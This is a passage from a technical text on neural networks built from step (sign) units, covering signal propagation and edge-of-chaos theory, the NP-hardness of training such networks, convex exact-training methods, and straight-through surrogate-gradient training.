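Unrelated inputs differ in about 500 of 1,000 units. The exact number varies by chance, so the measured correlation between two unrelated patterns of n signs is typically about 1/√n in size, which is 0.03 for a width of 1,000. By the ninth layer, the similar pair's correlation has fallen below this level.

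Widening the network can keep the signal visible, but the width required grows exponentially with depth. Each layer multiplies the correlation by about 2/π, while the noise shrinks only with the square root of the width, so each additional layer requires about 2.5 times as many units in every layer to keep the signal equally visible. Ten more layers would require more than 8,000 times as many units per layer.

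The slope of the map is

2 / (π√(1 − C²))

At the fixed point, C = 0, the slope is 2/π, or 0.637, which gives a depth scale of 2.2 layers. As C approaches 1, the slope grows without limit, so very small differences expand fastest. If two patterns in a layer of 1,000 sign units differ in one unit, the patterns they produce differ on average in about 20 units in the next layer, 91 in the one after and 195 in the third.

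This comes from the jump in the activation function. *Transient chaotic dimensionality expansion by recurrent networks* (2020) points out that an activation function with a finite slope also gives a finite slope at C = 1, which is why smooth networks have a boundary that designers can aim for. *Edge of chaos and avalanches in neural networks* (2019) finds that in random recurrent networks of binary units, any activity that persists is chaotic. This result should hold widely, except where the connections have a special structure such as symmetry.

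### Biases and random rounding

Adding random biases changes the map to

M(C) = (v(2/π) arcsin C + b) / (v + b)

because both inputs receive the same biases, which raises their correlation. A network with large biases can therefore look as though it preserves similarity. With v = b, a pair that starts at 0.9 has a correlation of 0.80 after five layers. But an unrelated pair, starting at 0, has a correlation of 0.78. All pairs are converging to 0.79, and the depth scale has dropped from 2.2 layers to 1.5.

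Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2019), in *A Mean Field Theory of Quantized Deep Networks*, proved that no choice of weight and bias variances carries a signal further than zero bias does. The map's curve bends upwards between C = 0 and C = 1 and reaches the point (1, 1) with infinite slope, so just before that point it lies below the diagonal, the line on which the output correlation equals the input correlation. It can meet the diagonal again only at a lower correlation, C\*, where its slope χ is less than 1. Biases raise C\*, which moves it to a steeper part of the arcsine, but they also reduce the weights' share of the total variance. The second effect is stronger, so χ never exceeds 2/π.

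Random rounding does not help either. In this method a unit adds random noise to its total before taking the sign, so an input near the threshold sometimes gives +1 and sometimes −1. If the noise has r times the variance of the total itself, the map without biases becomes

M(C) = (2/π) arcsin(C / (1 + r))

With threshold noise at r = 1, the slope at C = 0 halves to 0.318, and the depth scale falls to 0.9 layers. Two runs on the same input with independent noise have a correlation of only 1/3 after one layer. Blumenfeld and colleagues proved that more noise always reduces the slope at the fixed point, with or without biases. Threshold noise makes Ikemoto's network trainable, but in a deep network it shortens the distance the signal travels.

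### More output levels

The limit loosens quickly when units have more than two possible outputs. Blumenfeld and colleagues replaced the single step with a staircase of N evenly spaced levels. Any finite staircase still has infinite slope at C = 1, so χ cannot reach 1. It can come close, however, if the designer picks the right weight variance. The variance matters here because it determines how many of the steps a typical total input covers. With the best choice and no biases, the depth scale for large N is approximately:

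ξ ≈ ½(N + 1)^1.82

The exponent is a fit to numerical solutions of the equations, not an exact result. Sixteen levels, which take four bits to store, give a depth scale of about 87 layers, and 256 levels give about 12,000. When the number of levels is large, doubling it multiplies the depth scale by about 3.5. A search over a million staircases for each number of levels tested found no improvement from uneven spacing.

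Blumenfeld and colleagues tested the formula by training networks with 2,048 units per layer on MNIST, at depths from 10 to 220 layers, using the straight-through estimator in the backward pass. After 1,600 updates, test accuracy was high in networks up to about four depth scales deep. After 16,000 updates, networks deeper than about six depth scales still could not be trained, the same limit Schoenholz and colleagues had found for smooth networks.

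The forward pass, rather than the substitute derivative, seems to have caused this failure. Blumenfeld and colleagues rescaled the derivative in a network with ten levels so that gradients neither grew nor shrank on the way back, and this made no significant difference. In a separate test with three levels, six depth scales come to about 37 layers, and every 40-layer network failed to train within 20,000 updates, although the experimenters had searched for the best learning rate.

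For units with two output levels in a plain fully connected network, six depth scales come to only about 13 layers. Blumenfeld and colleagues argue that convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, cannot exceed this depth, and that a similar limit applies to the memory of recurrent networks. They did not analyse batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's total using its average and spread over a batch of examples. Other researchers have found it important in training such networks.

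### Distinct inputs and similar inputs

The claim that information passes through an untuned network can mean either that different inputs still produce different outputs or that similar inputs still produce similar ones. A chaotic network can keep inputs distinct while turning similar inputs into dissimilar outputs.

A wide random network of sign units almost always keeps inputs distinct. Two patterns that differ in one unit out of 1,000 have less than one chance in a hundred million of producing identical patterns in the next layer, and the difference grows in later layers. The final pattern therefore still identifies the input, and an output unit trained on it could memorise random labels for up to about 2,000 examples, by Cover's estimate of two per weight. A hash function has the same property. It turns a file into a short code that changes completely when a single character changes,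 so the code identifies the file but doesn't show which other files resemble it.

To generalise, a network needs similar inputs to keep similar hidden patterns. When the perceptron rule corrects a mistake on one input, the total for a second input changes in proportion to the correlation between their hidden patterns. With 1,000 sign units and an initial correlation of 0.9, the average change is 713 after one random layer and 141 after five. After ten it is 15, less than the typical chance variation of 32. The correction is then about as likely to move the similar input's total in the wrong direction as it would be for an unrelated input.

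Blumenfeld and colleagues make the same point about gradient descent. Early in the training of a very wide network, an update changes the output for a new input according to a measure of that input's similarity to the training examples. If the layers make all pairs of inputs equally similar, the change no longer depends on the new input's class. The network may still fit its training examples, but its error on a typical new input should not improve.

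Poole and colleagues sent a circle of inputs through a random tanh network in the chaotic phase, and the circle became a tangled curve whose curvature grew exponentially with depth. They also proved that shallow networks cannot compute such functions efficiently. These results are good evidence that deep networks can express very complicated functions. But a random complicated function is unlikely to be useful for sorting photographs, and the stretching that creates the complexity also separates similar inputs.

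In the ordered phase, similar inputs stay close together, but inputs from different classes also converge until an output layer cannot reliably distinguish them. A network must be near the boundary between the ordered and chaotic phases to transmit useful signals, and fully connected layers of sign units have no such boundary.

### Sparse wiring

Fewer connections per unit slow the spread of small differences. The clearest evidence comes from reservoirs, random recurrent networks with a trained output, where each time step corresponds to a layer. Büsing, Schrauwen and Legenstein (2010), in *Connectivity, Dynamics, and Memory in Reservoir Computing with Binary and Analog Neurons*, built reservoirs of 150 units. Each unit received the outputs of K randomly chosen units and an external input shared by all units, a random sequence of +1s and −1s. They trained a linear classifier to determine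 from the current state whether a group of recent inputs had an even or odd number of −1s, or to compute a randomly chosen function of five recent inputs.

With binary units, reservoirs with K = 3 reached a clearly higher peak performance than reservoirs with K = 24. With 64 output levels per unit, the number of connections made little difference to the peak.

The θ/π formula explains much of this. Each unit in such a network feeds K others on average. If the network has no external input and one unit changes, the expected number of changed units one step later is 1.2 for K = 3 and 3.1 for K = 24, compared with 20 in a fully connected network of 1,000 units. External input lowers these numbers because each unit receives the same input in both copies of the network, and the effect is larger when the weights are small. An experimenter can therefore choose a weight size at which one change causes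 one further change on average, which puts the network on the boundary between order and chaos.

That choice is much more delicate with dense wiring. As the weights grow, a binary reservoir with K = 3 passes gradually from order to chaos, while one with K = 24 switches abruptly. Büsing and colleagues measured the consequences with two tests that match the distinction between keeping inputs distinct and keeping similar ones together:

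- They fed the reservoir 150 random input sequences and counted how many of the resulting states were linearly independent, meaning that no state was a weighted sum of the others. A high count means that the output layer can tell the sequences apart.
- They repeated the count with 150 sequences that all ended in the same three inputs. Here a low count is better for a task that depends only on those three, because it means that older inputs have little effect on the state.

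The gap between the two counts was larger at K = 3 than at K = 24. In the densely connected network, the weights that made recent inputs distinguishable also amplified differences from long ago. *On Computational Power and the Order-Chaos Phase Transition in Reservoir Computing*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers (Schrauwen, Büsing and Legenstein), uses this to derive a simple predictor of performance. The predictor is the distance between two states whose inputs differed two steps ago, minus the distance between two states whose inputs differed in the distant past. For binary units, it closely tracked the measured performance.

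Even with sparse wiring, a step network does not have a long memory. In reservoirs close to the boundary, the number of past inputs that the output could recover grew only logarithmically with the number of units. Multiplying the units by ten therefore adds the same number of recoverable inputs whether the network starts with 100 units or 1,000.

Three connections per unit is not always best. The best value of K rose when Büsing and colleagues added a negative bias so that only 30%, 10% or 3% of the units were active at a time, although performance generally fell. *The connectivity degree controls the difficulty of RBN reservoir design* (2023) studies random Boolean networks, which also consist of on–off units. In small reservoirs, a parameter for the network's balance affected performance more than K did. On some prediction tasks, reservoirs of 1,000 units outperformed reservoirs of 10,000.

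### Finite width and the choice of weight variance

Mean-field theory is exact only for infinitely wide layers, so the boundary could be elsewhere in a real network. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, calculated where it is for smooth units. In a layer of finite width, the factor by which a small distance between two inputs grows or shrinks varies randomly. Suppose that each layer multiplies the distance by either 1.1 or 0.9, with equal probability. The average distance over many networks stays the same, but a typical network gets about equal numbers of each factor. Since 1.1 × 0.9 is 0.99, the typical distance shrinks by 1% every two layers.

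To make up for this, the weights must be slightly larger than the infinite-width theory suggests. For tanh networks of width n with a bias variance of 0.05, Caesar found that the weight variance at the boundary rises by about 8/n. At a width of 64, the formula gives an increase of 0.12, and simulations gave 0.14. Without the correction, a typical network of that width shrinks the squared distance between nearby inputs by a factor of 14 over 100 layers.

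The finite-width correction does not help with step units. Caesar's calculation uses the slope of the activation function, and the derivation covers smooth units and units with a kink, such as ReLU, but not units with a jump. Sign units also have no boundary that finite width could shift, because their map is infinitely steep at C = 1 for every choice of variances.

Smooth networks lose some information even on the boundary, which is the most favourable setting. There, 1 − C still shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/L after L layers, so pairs that began with different similarities gradually end up with nearly the same one. Caesar estimated how much information about the similarity of two inputs gets through a tanh network on the boundary. With 40 layers, his fitted formula gives only about 0.8 bits per pair at a width of 64 and about 2 bits at a width of 512.

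Caesar tested how much training depends on that set-up, using tanh networks with 32 layers of 64 units on MNIST, without normalisation or shortcut connections. With the default weight variance of the PyTorch software library, accuracy was 11.35%, about the same as guessing among ten digits. With variances chosen by his own rule, it was 95.2%. At 96 layers, accuracy was 90.3% with his rule and 71.3% with an older standard choice. Most of this advantage came from choosing a good point on the boundary and scaling the first layer correctly, and very little from the finite-width correction.

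Choosing the variances is a form of tuning. It takes much less tuning than learning a mask, because it sets two or three numbers for the whole network and uses no labelled examples, but it is enough to determine whether a deep smooth network passes on a usable signal. So even for smooth units, the evidence covers only random weights with carefully chosen variances.

### Real-valued shortcuts

A shortcut connection, also called a residual connection, adds a layer's input to its output, so part of the signal skips the layer. Blumenfeld and colleagues note that suitable initial weights can make such connections carry signals beyond their depth limit. The arcsine map shows why. Suppose that a step layer passes its outputs through fresh random weights and adds the results to the running totals, and that this new contribution makes up a share s of the variance of the sum. The correlation then becomes

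(1 − s)C + s(2/π) arcsin C

Near C = 0, the slope is 1 − 0.363s. If each layer contributes a tenth of the variance (s = 0.1), the depth scale rises from 2.2 layers to 27. In a common arrangement, every layer adds a contribution of the same size to a running total, so s shrinks with depth. If the input also starts at that size, about a fifth of a small initial correlation survives 100 layers, compared with about 2 parts in 10²⁰ in a plain stack of 100 sign layers.

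This works only if the running total is real-valued, because taking its sign after every addition would apply the arcsine map to the whole signal again. Trained binary networks also use real-valued shortcuts, but this is little evidence that an untuned stack of step units transmits information well. The similarity survives because a copy of the input bypasses the step units.

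## Why finding good weights for a small step network can be intractable

The hidden weights of a deep step network need tuning because random weights destroy the similarity between inputs, but backpropagation cannot tune them. An alternative is to search directly for weights that fit the examples. No known algorithm does this quickly in every case, even for a network with only two hidden units. However, the same is true of ReLU networks, and exact methods work when the data have few dimensions.

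### The training problem

Complexity theorists study training as a yes-or-no question. Given a fixed architecture, a set of examples and a target loss, do any weights bring the loss down to the target? If the target is zero, the network must get every example right. A procedure that always finds such weights when they exist can also be used to answer the question, so finding the weights is at least as hard as deciding whether they exist.

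An algorithm counts as fast here if its running time is polynomial, meaning at most some fixed power of the size of the problem. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody knows a polynomial algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe that none exists. NP-hardness describes the worst case, so many instances of an NP-hard problem may still be easy.

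If some set of weights lets a single step unit classify every example correctly, linear programming can find one in polynomial time, because each example requires the unit's total to be positive or negative, which is a linear inequality in the weights. If no such weights exist, finding the weights that make the fewest mistakes is NP-hard when the number of inputs isn't fixed, as Khalife and colleagues show using an earlier result on separating planes.

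### A network with three step units

Even with only two hidden units, it is hard to decide whether a step network can classify a given set of examples without error. Blum and Rivest proved this in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* for a fixed architecture with n binary inputs, two hidden step units that each receive every input, and one step unit as the output. All the weights and thresholds are free.

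Each hidden unit divides the input space with a flat boundary, so the two units divide it into four regions. The output unit receives only the two hidden outputs and cannot compute their XOR. To fit examples that one boundary cannot separate, the network must therefore put all the examples of one class, and no others, in a single region.

Blum and Rivest proved that finding good weights for a small step network is hard by translating a known NP-complete problem, set splitting, into training examples. The task in set splitting is to decide whether some items can be divided into two groups so that no listed subset falls entirely within one group. For example, if the items are 1, 2 and 3 and the listed subsets are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, putting items 1 and 3 in one group and item 2 in the other solves the problem.

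The translation gives each item its own input. The point with every input at 0 is a positive example, each point with a single 1 is a negative example, and each listed subset becomes a positive example with 1s for its members. The hidden weights then come from the split above. The first unit's total is ½ − x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ and the second's is ½ + 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃.

| Example | Label | First total | Second total |
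|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | positive | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0, 0) | negative | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| (0, 1, 0) | negative | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1) | negative | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| (1, 1, 0) | positive | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| (0, 1, 1) | positive | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Both units are on for every positive example and at least one is off for every negative example, so an output unit can classify all six examples correctly by computing the AND of the two units.

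The translation also works in reverse. Suppose one hidden unit is on at (0, 0, 0) but off at both (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Its bias b is then positive, and its first two weights are each at most −b. At (1, 1, 0) its total is also at most −b, so it is off and the network misclassifies a positive example. In a correct network, therefore, no unit is off for every item in a listed subset, and grouping the items by which unit is off for them gives a valid split. If the list also included {1, 3}, two of the three items would still have to share a group, so no valid split would exist and no weights would fit the examples.

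This argument assumes that the output unit computes AND. Blum and Rivest added three inputs and six examples that rule out the other possibilities. A fast training algorithm for this network could therefore be used to solve set splitting, and every other problem in NP, quickly.

### Two inputs are enough

Blum and Rivest's problem becomes hard as the number of inputs grows. Froese and Hertrich (2024), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, proved that training is still NP-hard with two-dimensional data if the number of hidden units can grow. Their networks have one hidden layer of step units and a linear output, and the result holds even when the target error is zero.

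The proof starts from a logic puzzle in which each clause lists three variables, and the task is to set every variable to true or false so that each clause contains exactly one true variable. Each variable and each clause gets its own cluster of data points in the plane. A network with just enough units can fit a cluster only with a stripe, a band between two parallel boundaries where the output rises by 1. A variable's stripe can have one of two slopes, one for true and one for false, and a clause's stripe can have one of three, one for each variable that could be the true one.

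More data points, all labelled 1, make these choices agree. Each lies where a clause's stripe for one of its variables would cross that variable's "false" stripe. Exactly one of the two stripes must cover the point, because the output would be 0 if neither did and 2 if both did. The variable must therefore be true if the clause selects it and false otherwise. A puzzle with ten variables and ten clauses becomes a training problem with 40 step units.

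Froese and Hertrich also considered networks with just two hidden step units and data of any dimension. They showed that the exponent on the number of examples in the training time must grow at least in proportion to the number of inputs, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time exponential in its number of variables.

They proved matching results for ReLU networks. Training a ReLU network with one hidden layer is NP-hard with two-dimensional data and zero target error, and the lower bound on the exponent holds with four hidden ReLU units. The proofs are closely related because a pair of ReLU units can approximate a step with a steep ramp. Bertschinger and colleagues showed that training a ReLU network with two inputs and two outputs is complete for a class of problems about real-number equations. This class is thought to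 be larger than NP, so this training problem is probably harder still.

ReLU networks are also hard to train in the worst case, yet gradient descent trains them routinely. Worst-case hardness therefore does not explain why researchers gave up step units. The practical difference is that step networks lack a useful gradient.

### What the hardness results leave open

The problem stops being hard if the network is large enough. With m examples, m − 1 hidden step units and an output bias can fit any labels. The units' thresholds are placed along a direction in which all the examples have different positions, with one threshold between each pair of neighbours. If the labels along this direction are 3, 5 and 4, an output bias of 3 and output weights of +2 and −1 reproduce them. Finding the weights takes little more work than sorting a list, although a step function along an arbitrary direction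 is unlikely to predict new data well. The hardness proofs concern networks with fewer hidden units than this construction needs.

The proofs also rely on carefully placed data points, and real data may be much easier to fit. An approximate fit may be enough, too. Because the target error is zero, Froese and Hertrich's results rule out fast algorithms that come within any constant factor of the lowest error, but not ones that allow a small fixed amount of extra error. Stephen Judd showed earlier that getting even two-thirds of the examples right can be NP-complete, but his networks had irregular wiring and grew with the number of inputs.

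A learner can also avoid the difficulty by producing a different kind of predictor. Blum and Rivest give the example of a network whose output unit computes XOR of two hidden units. Fitting this network is NP-complete if inputs can take three values. But XOR depends only on whether the two hidden totals have the same sign, which the sign of their product shows. Multiplying out this product gives a weighted sum of the original inputs and products of pairs of inputs. A single step unit that also receives these pairwise products, about 5,000 of them for 100 inputs, can therefore classify the same examples, and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time.

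### Learners free to output any predictor

Learning theorists call a learner improper if it may output any kind of predictor. Hardness results for improper learners are stronger because they still hold when the learner uses a different architecture. The best-studied case is the intersection of halfspaces. A halfspace is the set of inputs that turn on one step unit, and an intersection of k halfspaces is the set of inputs that turn on all k units. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that these functions are a special class of two-layer step networks.

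The learner can infer from a positive example that every unit should be on, but from a negative example only that at least one should be off, not which one. *Learning Functions of Halfspaces* (Alman, Patel and Servedio, 2026) notes that researchers have long attributed the difficulty to this credit assignment problem. A small network of this kind has a low VC dimension, so the obstacle is computation, not a shortage of data.

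Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov used cryptography to prove the first hardness result for improper learners of intersections of halfspaces. In a public-key system, anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. Klivans and Sherstov showed that intersections of halfspaces can express the decryption function of one such system. An attacker with a fast learner for these intersections could encrypt many known bits, train on the results and learn to decrypt. If the system is secure, no such learner can exist, whatever form its predictor takes.

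The security of this system depends on lattice problems. A lattice is the set of all points reached by adding whole-number multiples of some basis vectors. The basic problem is to find its shortest nonzero vector. *Learning Kernel-Based Halfspaces with the Zero-One Loss* (2010) states the assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm can find this vector in n dimensions, even when it is shorter than every lattice vector in a different direction by a factor of about n^1.5. Klivans and Sherstov's result applies when the number of halfspaces is at least some fixed power of the number of inputs, such as its square root.

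Tiegel (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, proved hardness for far fewer halfspaces. With n inputs, doing even slightly better than guessing takes more than polynomial time once the number of halfspaces grows faster than log log n. This result requires a stronger assumption, that even a quantum computer needs exponential time to approximate certain short lattice vectors. Without any such assumption, Tiegel also proved a limit on algorithms that use the data only through approximate averages. To learn k halfspaces, they need either exponentially many averages or averages whose error shrinks like 1/n raised to a power proportional to k.

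Learning can still be hard when each unit is connected to only a few inputs. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026) proves that intersections of halfspaces are hard to learn even when each halfspace depends on fewer than about log n of the n inputs. The proof relies on a hardness assumption about learning with errors, the problem of solving linear equations whose answers contain small random errors.

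These results apply to all networks, whatever their activation function, because the limit comes from what the network has to learn. A ReLU network trained by backpropagation is also an improper learner, so if the cryptographic assumptions hold, it must also fail on some of these functions and data.

The question is still open for two halfspaces. Tiegel reports that there is no known polynomial-time algorithm for arbitrary data and no evidence that one is impossible, although finding two step units that fit the data is NP-hard. Alman and colleagues gave the first algorithm whose running time is less than exponential in n, with an exponent that grows roughly as the square root of n.

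The method deals with credit assignment directly. It picks a random direction and keeps only the examples that lie far enough along it. Occasionally the direction is close enough to the first unit's weight vector that this unit gives the same output for nearly all the examples kept. If the unit is on, the labels depend only on the second unit, which linear programming can learn. If the unit is off, nearly all the labels are negative. Either way, the algorithm can predict these examples well and guess the more common label for the rest. Boosting, a standard technique, then combines many such slightly useful predictors into an accurate one. The method is slow because a suitable direction turns up only about once in 2^√n attempts, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent.

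Learning is much easier when the data are well-behaved. *Robust Learning of Multi-Index Models under Logconcave Distributions via Weak Partial Learners* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm for learning any function of a fixed number of halfspaces when the inputs follow a log-concave distribution, such as the normal distribution. The algorithm also tolerates some wrong labels.

Learning is also easier with a margin, meaning that no example lies close to a boundary. *Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin* (2026) describes an earlier algorithm that takes polynomial time if the margin stays fixed as the problem grows. For narrow margins, however, no known algorithm has a guarantee for two halfspaces like the perceptron's for one. *Learning Intersections of Two Margin Halfspaces under Factorizable Distributions* (2025) reports polynomial-time algorithms only under strong assumptions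 about the data. Tiegel's hard examples also have a margin.

### Counting activation patterns

Exact training is possible because a step unit can produce only finitely many lists of outputs on a finite set of examples. Its weights can take infinitely many values, but they affect the loss only through the list the unit produces, called its activation pattern.

Ergen and colleagues consider three examples on a line, at −1, 0 and 1. A single step unit can produce six output patterns: 000, 001, 011, 111, 110 and 100. It cannot produce 010 or 101. For four points at the corners of a square, a step unit can produce 14 of the 16 patterns, all except XOR and its opposite.

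In general, m examples with n inputs allow at most

2 · [C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, n)]

patterns, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For four points in the plane this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. The count grows roughly as mⁿ when there are many more examples than inputs, far more slowly than the 2ᵐ conceivable patterns.

Khalife and colleagues use this to train a network exactly. Their algorithm tries every combination of patterns for the first hidden layer. Each combination fixes every hidden output, so finding the best output weights is a convex problem, which standard methods solve. The algorithm keeps the best network it finds. With four points in the plane and two hidden units, there are 14 × 14 = 196 combinations. With 100 points there are about 98 million, and increasing the hidden units to ten raises that to about 10⁴⁰.

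Further layers add to the running time, but by an amount that does not depend on the number of examples. A unit in the second layer receives only the binary outputs of the first. If the first layer has two outputs, the unit can compute only 14 different functions of them, however many examples there are. Khalife and colleagues proved that the running time's exponential dependence on the number of inputs is unavoidable unless P = NP. Froese and Hertrich later showed that fixing the number of inputs does not make the running time polynomial in the network's width.

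### A convex version of the problem

Ergen and colleagues avoid choosing among combinations by starting with a network that has one hidden unit for every possible pattern. Put the patterns in a table Φ, with a row for each example and a column for each pattern, and let y be the list of desired outputs. Training then means choosing output weights v that minimise

½‖Φv − y‖² + β · Σ|vⱼ|

This is a standard convex problem called the Lasso. The second term penalises the total size of the weights and sets most of them to exactly zero, which removes the corresponding units from the network. At most m + 1 units need to remain.

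Ergen and colleagues proved that the result is also optimal for an ordinary step network that has enough hidden units and is trained with weight decay, a common penalty on squared weights. In their version, each hidden unit outputs 0 or an adjustable height s. This height and the output weight v affect the network's output only through their product. For a given product, the penalty ½(s² + v²) is lowest when s and v are equal in size, where it equals |sv|, so the squared penalty becomes a penalty on the product's absolute size. The weights into the hidden unit can be ignored in the penalty because shrinking them all together doesn't change the output.

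This does not contradict the NP-hardness results. The theorem requires a wide enough network, possibly with more hidden units than examples, and the table can be enormous. Solving the problem takes time roughly proportional to the cube of the number of patterns. For 100 examples, the numbers are:

| Inputs | Possible patterns | Patterns cubed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 8 million |
| 2 | 9,902 | about 10¹² |
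| 5 | 151 million | about 3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 35 trillion | about 4 × 10⁴⁰ |

Finding good weights is manageable on a laptop with two inputs but out of reach with ten. The difficulty depends on the rank of the data, which is the number of linearly independent inputs. Data with many inputs can still be manageable if most of them are weighted sums of a few others.

Different networks can also reach the same lowest training loss. To fit XOR exactly, the absolute values of the output weights must add up to at least 2, and more than one network reaches this minimum. One has two units, each with an output weight of 1 and each responding to a different positive example. Another gives +1 to a unit for "at least one input is on" and −1 to a unit for "both are on". Even when a unit's outputs on the training examples are fixed, many different boundaries produce those outputs but treat new inputs differently.

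### Experiments with the convex method

Ergen and colleagues could not list every pattern on real data, so they drew random hidden weights, recorded the patterns these produced, and solved the Lasso problem for the output weights. The resulting network has a random hidden layer of step units and a trained output, much like Rosenblatt's perceptron.

The sampled method matched or beat the test accuracy of the straight-through estimator and three variants of it on nine of 13 two-class problems, and it was the fastest of the five methods on 11. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, it reached 81.6% in 9 seconds, against 81.0% in 84 seconds for the straight-through estimator. Most of the accuracy gains were about this small, and the largest was on a tic-tac-toe dataset, with 98.0% against 95.4%. These results are good evidence that random step units with a well-trained output can compete with substitute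 derivatives on small problems, but they do not test exact training of the hidden weights.

Tests on artificial data showed that a lower training loss does not guarantee better predictions. The sampled method reached a lower loss than the straight-through methods in every case. But with 50 examples of 50 inputs each, and with 20 examples of 100 inputs each, it was less accurate on new data.

Ergen and colleagues did find exact optima for deeper networks by first passing the data through another random layer. Its 1,000 step units gave the next layer enough inputs to produce every possible pattern on the training examples. The convex problem then has a simple direct solution. These networks beat the straight-through methods on both training loss and test accuracy. In a comparison with ten-layer networks, the straight-through methods could not fit the training data without batch normalisation,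 and were still less accurate with it. The training sets in these tests of the exact method had at most 100 examples.

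## Binarised and spiking networks trained with a substitute derivative

Exact training is practical only for small datasets, so nearly all large step networks use a cruder method. The forward pass keeps the step function, but the backward pass replaces its derivative with an invented nonzero slope, called a substitute derivative or surrogate gradient. This is still backpropagation, with one false factor in the chain rule, so it doesn't reduce memory use or remove the need for weight transport.

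A substitute derivative lets an error signal pass through step units. On ImageNet, the best versions of one standard network with one-bit weights and activations come within three percentage points of the full-precision original's accuracy, but they rely on real-valued parts that bypass the step units.

### Choosing a false slope

Let s(a) be the substitute slope for a unit whose total input is a. It takes the place of f′ in the backward recursion:

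δⱼ = s(aⱼ) · Σₖ wₖⱼ δₖ

There are three common choices:

- The identity version sets s(a) = 1 everywhere, as if the unit passed its input on unchanged.
- The clipped version sets s(a) = 1 when a is between −1 and 1, and 0 otherwise.
- Sigmoid-shaped versions use the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve, which is highest at the threshold and fades on both sides.

The first two are the usual forms of the straight-through estimator. Take again the network with one hidden unit, an input of 1, weights w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.8, a threshold of 0.5 and a desired output of 1. The hidden unit receives −0.3 and outputs 0, so the loss is 0.5. The identity version gives

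∂E/∂w₁ → (0 − 1) × 0.8 × 1 × 1 = −0.8

With a learning rate of 0.1, w₁ rises by 0.08 at each update. The loss does not change for the first three updates, even though the substitute gradient is moving w₁ in the right direction. At the fourth, w₁ reaches 0.52, the unit turns on and the loss drops to 0.02.

The clipped version also gives −0.8, because the total, −0.3, is inside its range. Using the slope of the logistic curve gives about −0.2. If the total had been −1.3, the clipped version would have given zero, and this example would have left w₁ unchanged.

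Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets*, trace the straight-through estimator to the perceptron. They credit Geoffrey Hinton with extending the identity version to several layers in 2012, and Itay Hubara and colleagues with the clipped version in 2016. Shekhovtsov and Yanush (2020), in *Reintroducing Straight-Through Estimators as Principled Methods for Stochastic Binary Networks*, dispute part of this history. They say that Hinton's units were random and that the backward pass used the slope of the units' firing probability.

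### One unit: the perceptron rule

For a single unit with squared loss, the identity version is exactly the perceptron rule. Let the output be y = sign(w · x) and the desired output d be +1 or −1. With a slope of 1, the update is

Δw = −ε(y − d)x

If the answer is right, y − d is zero and the weights stay as they are. If it is wrong, y is −d, so y − d is −2d and the update becomes 2εd x. A learning rate of ½ gives d x, the perceptron's correction. (A total of exactly zero must count as a mistake, as before.)

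The perceptron's limit of (R/γ)² mistakes therefore applies here too. The substitute derivative is harmless in this case because the unit's desired output is known, but it can be misleading in hidden units.

### An example that misleads

Keep the same network but change the desired output to 0.3, and hold w₂ at 0.8, as if other examples needed that value. The hidden unit is off, the output is 0 and the loss is 0.045. Turning the unit on would give an output of 0.8 and a loss of 0.125, so the unit should stay off. But the identity version gives

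∂E/∂w₁ → (0 − 0.3) × 0.8 × 1 × 1 = −0.24

and gradient descent raises w₁ until the unit turns on. The error is then +0.5, the false derivative is +0.4, and w₁ goes back down. With a learning rate of 0.1, the unit settles into a cycle in which it is on for three updates out of every eight.

The output averages 0.3 over the cycle, which is the desired value, but at any one moment it is either 0 or 0.8. With the substitute slope, training adjusts the weights as if the hidden unit's value could change gradually. A hidden value of 0.375 would be ideal, but a step unit cannot produce it.

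### One-bit weights and one-bit activations

A binarised network usually restricts both its weights and its activations to +1 and −1, but the two restrictions cause different problems. One-bit activations are step units, and each layer of them puts another substitute derivative in place of the true one in the chain rule. With one-bit weights and smooth activations, backpropagation can calculate a true derivative for every weight, but a weight restricted to +1 and −1 cannot move a small amount in the direction the derivative indicates.

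Binarised networks deal with this by keeping a hidden real-valued weight r behind each binary weight b:

b = sign(r)

Δr = −ε · ∂E/∂b

The forward and backward passes use the binary weight b, and the update goes to the hidden weight r. If r is 0.035 and each update lowers it by 0.01, b stays at +1 for three updates and flips to −1 at the fourth. The hidden weight accumulates small updates that would otherwise be lost. Jeong, Xin and Yin (2025) point out in *Beyond Discreteness* that if a network instead rounded its weights after every small update, the weights would never change, whatever their starting values. A weight of 1, for example, would become 0.99 and round back to 1.

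The rule for r also skips a sign function, so it is a second straight-through estimator, but it comes at the end of the calculation and its error does not pass to other layers. The finished network needs only b, which takes a thirty-second of the storage of the real-valued weights. Training requires storing both.

One paper argued that these hidden weights have no real meaning and "do not exist". Shekhovtsov and Yanush answer that a hidden weight r can set the probability that a random binary weight b is +1. If b is the sign of r plus uniform noise between −1 and 1, for example, r = 0.5 makes b equal to +1 with probability 0.75. Gradient descent on this probability, with r kept between −1 and 1, reproduces a procedure that Hubara's group had found by experiment. Without that limit on r, the update follows from mirror descent, a variant of gradient descent suited to probabilities. *AdaSTE*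 (2021) explains that mirror descent leaves out the slope of the inner function, as the straight-through estimator does.

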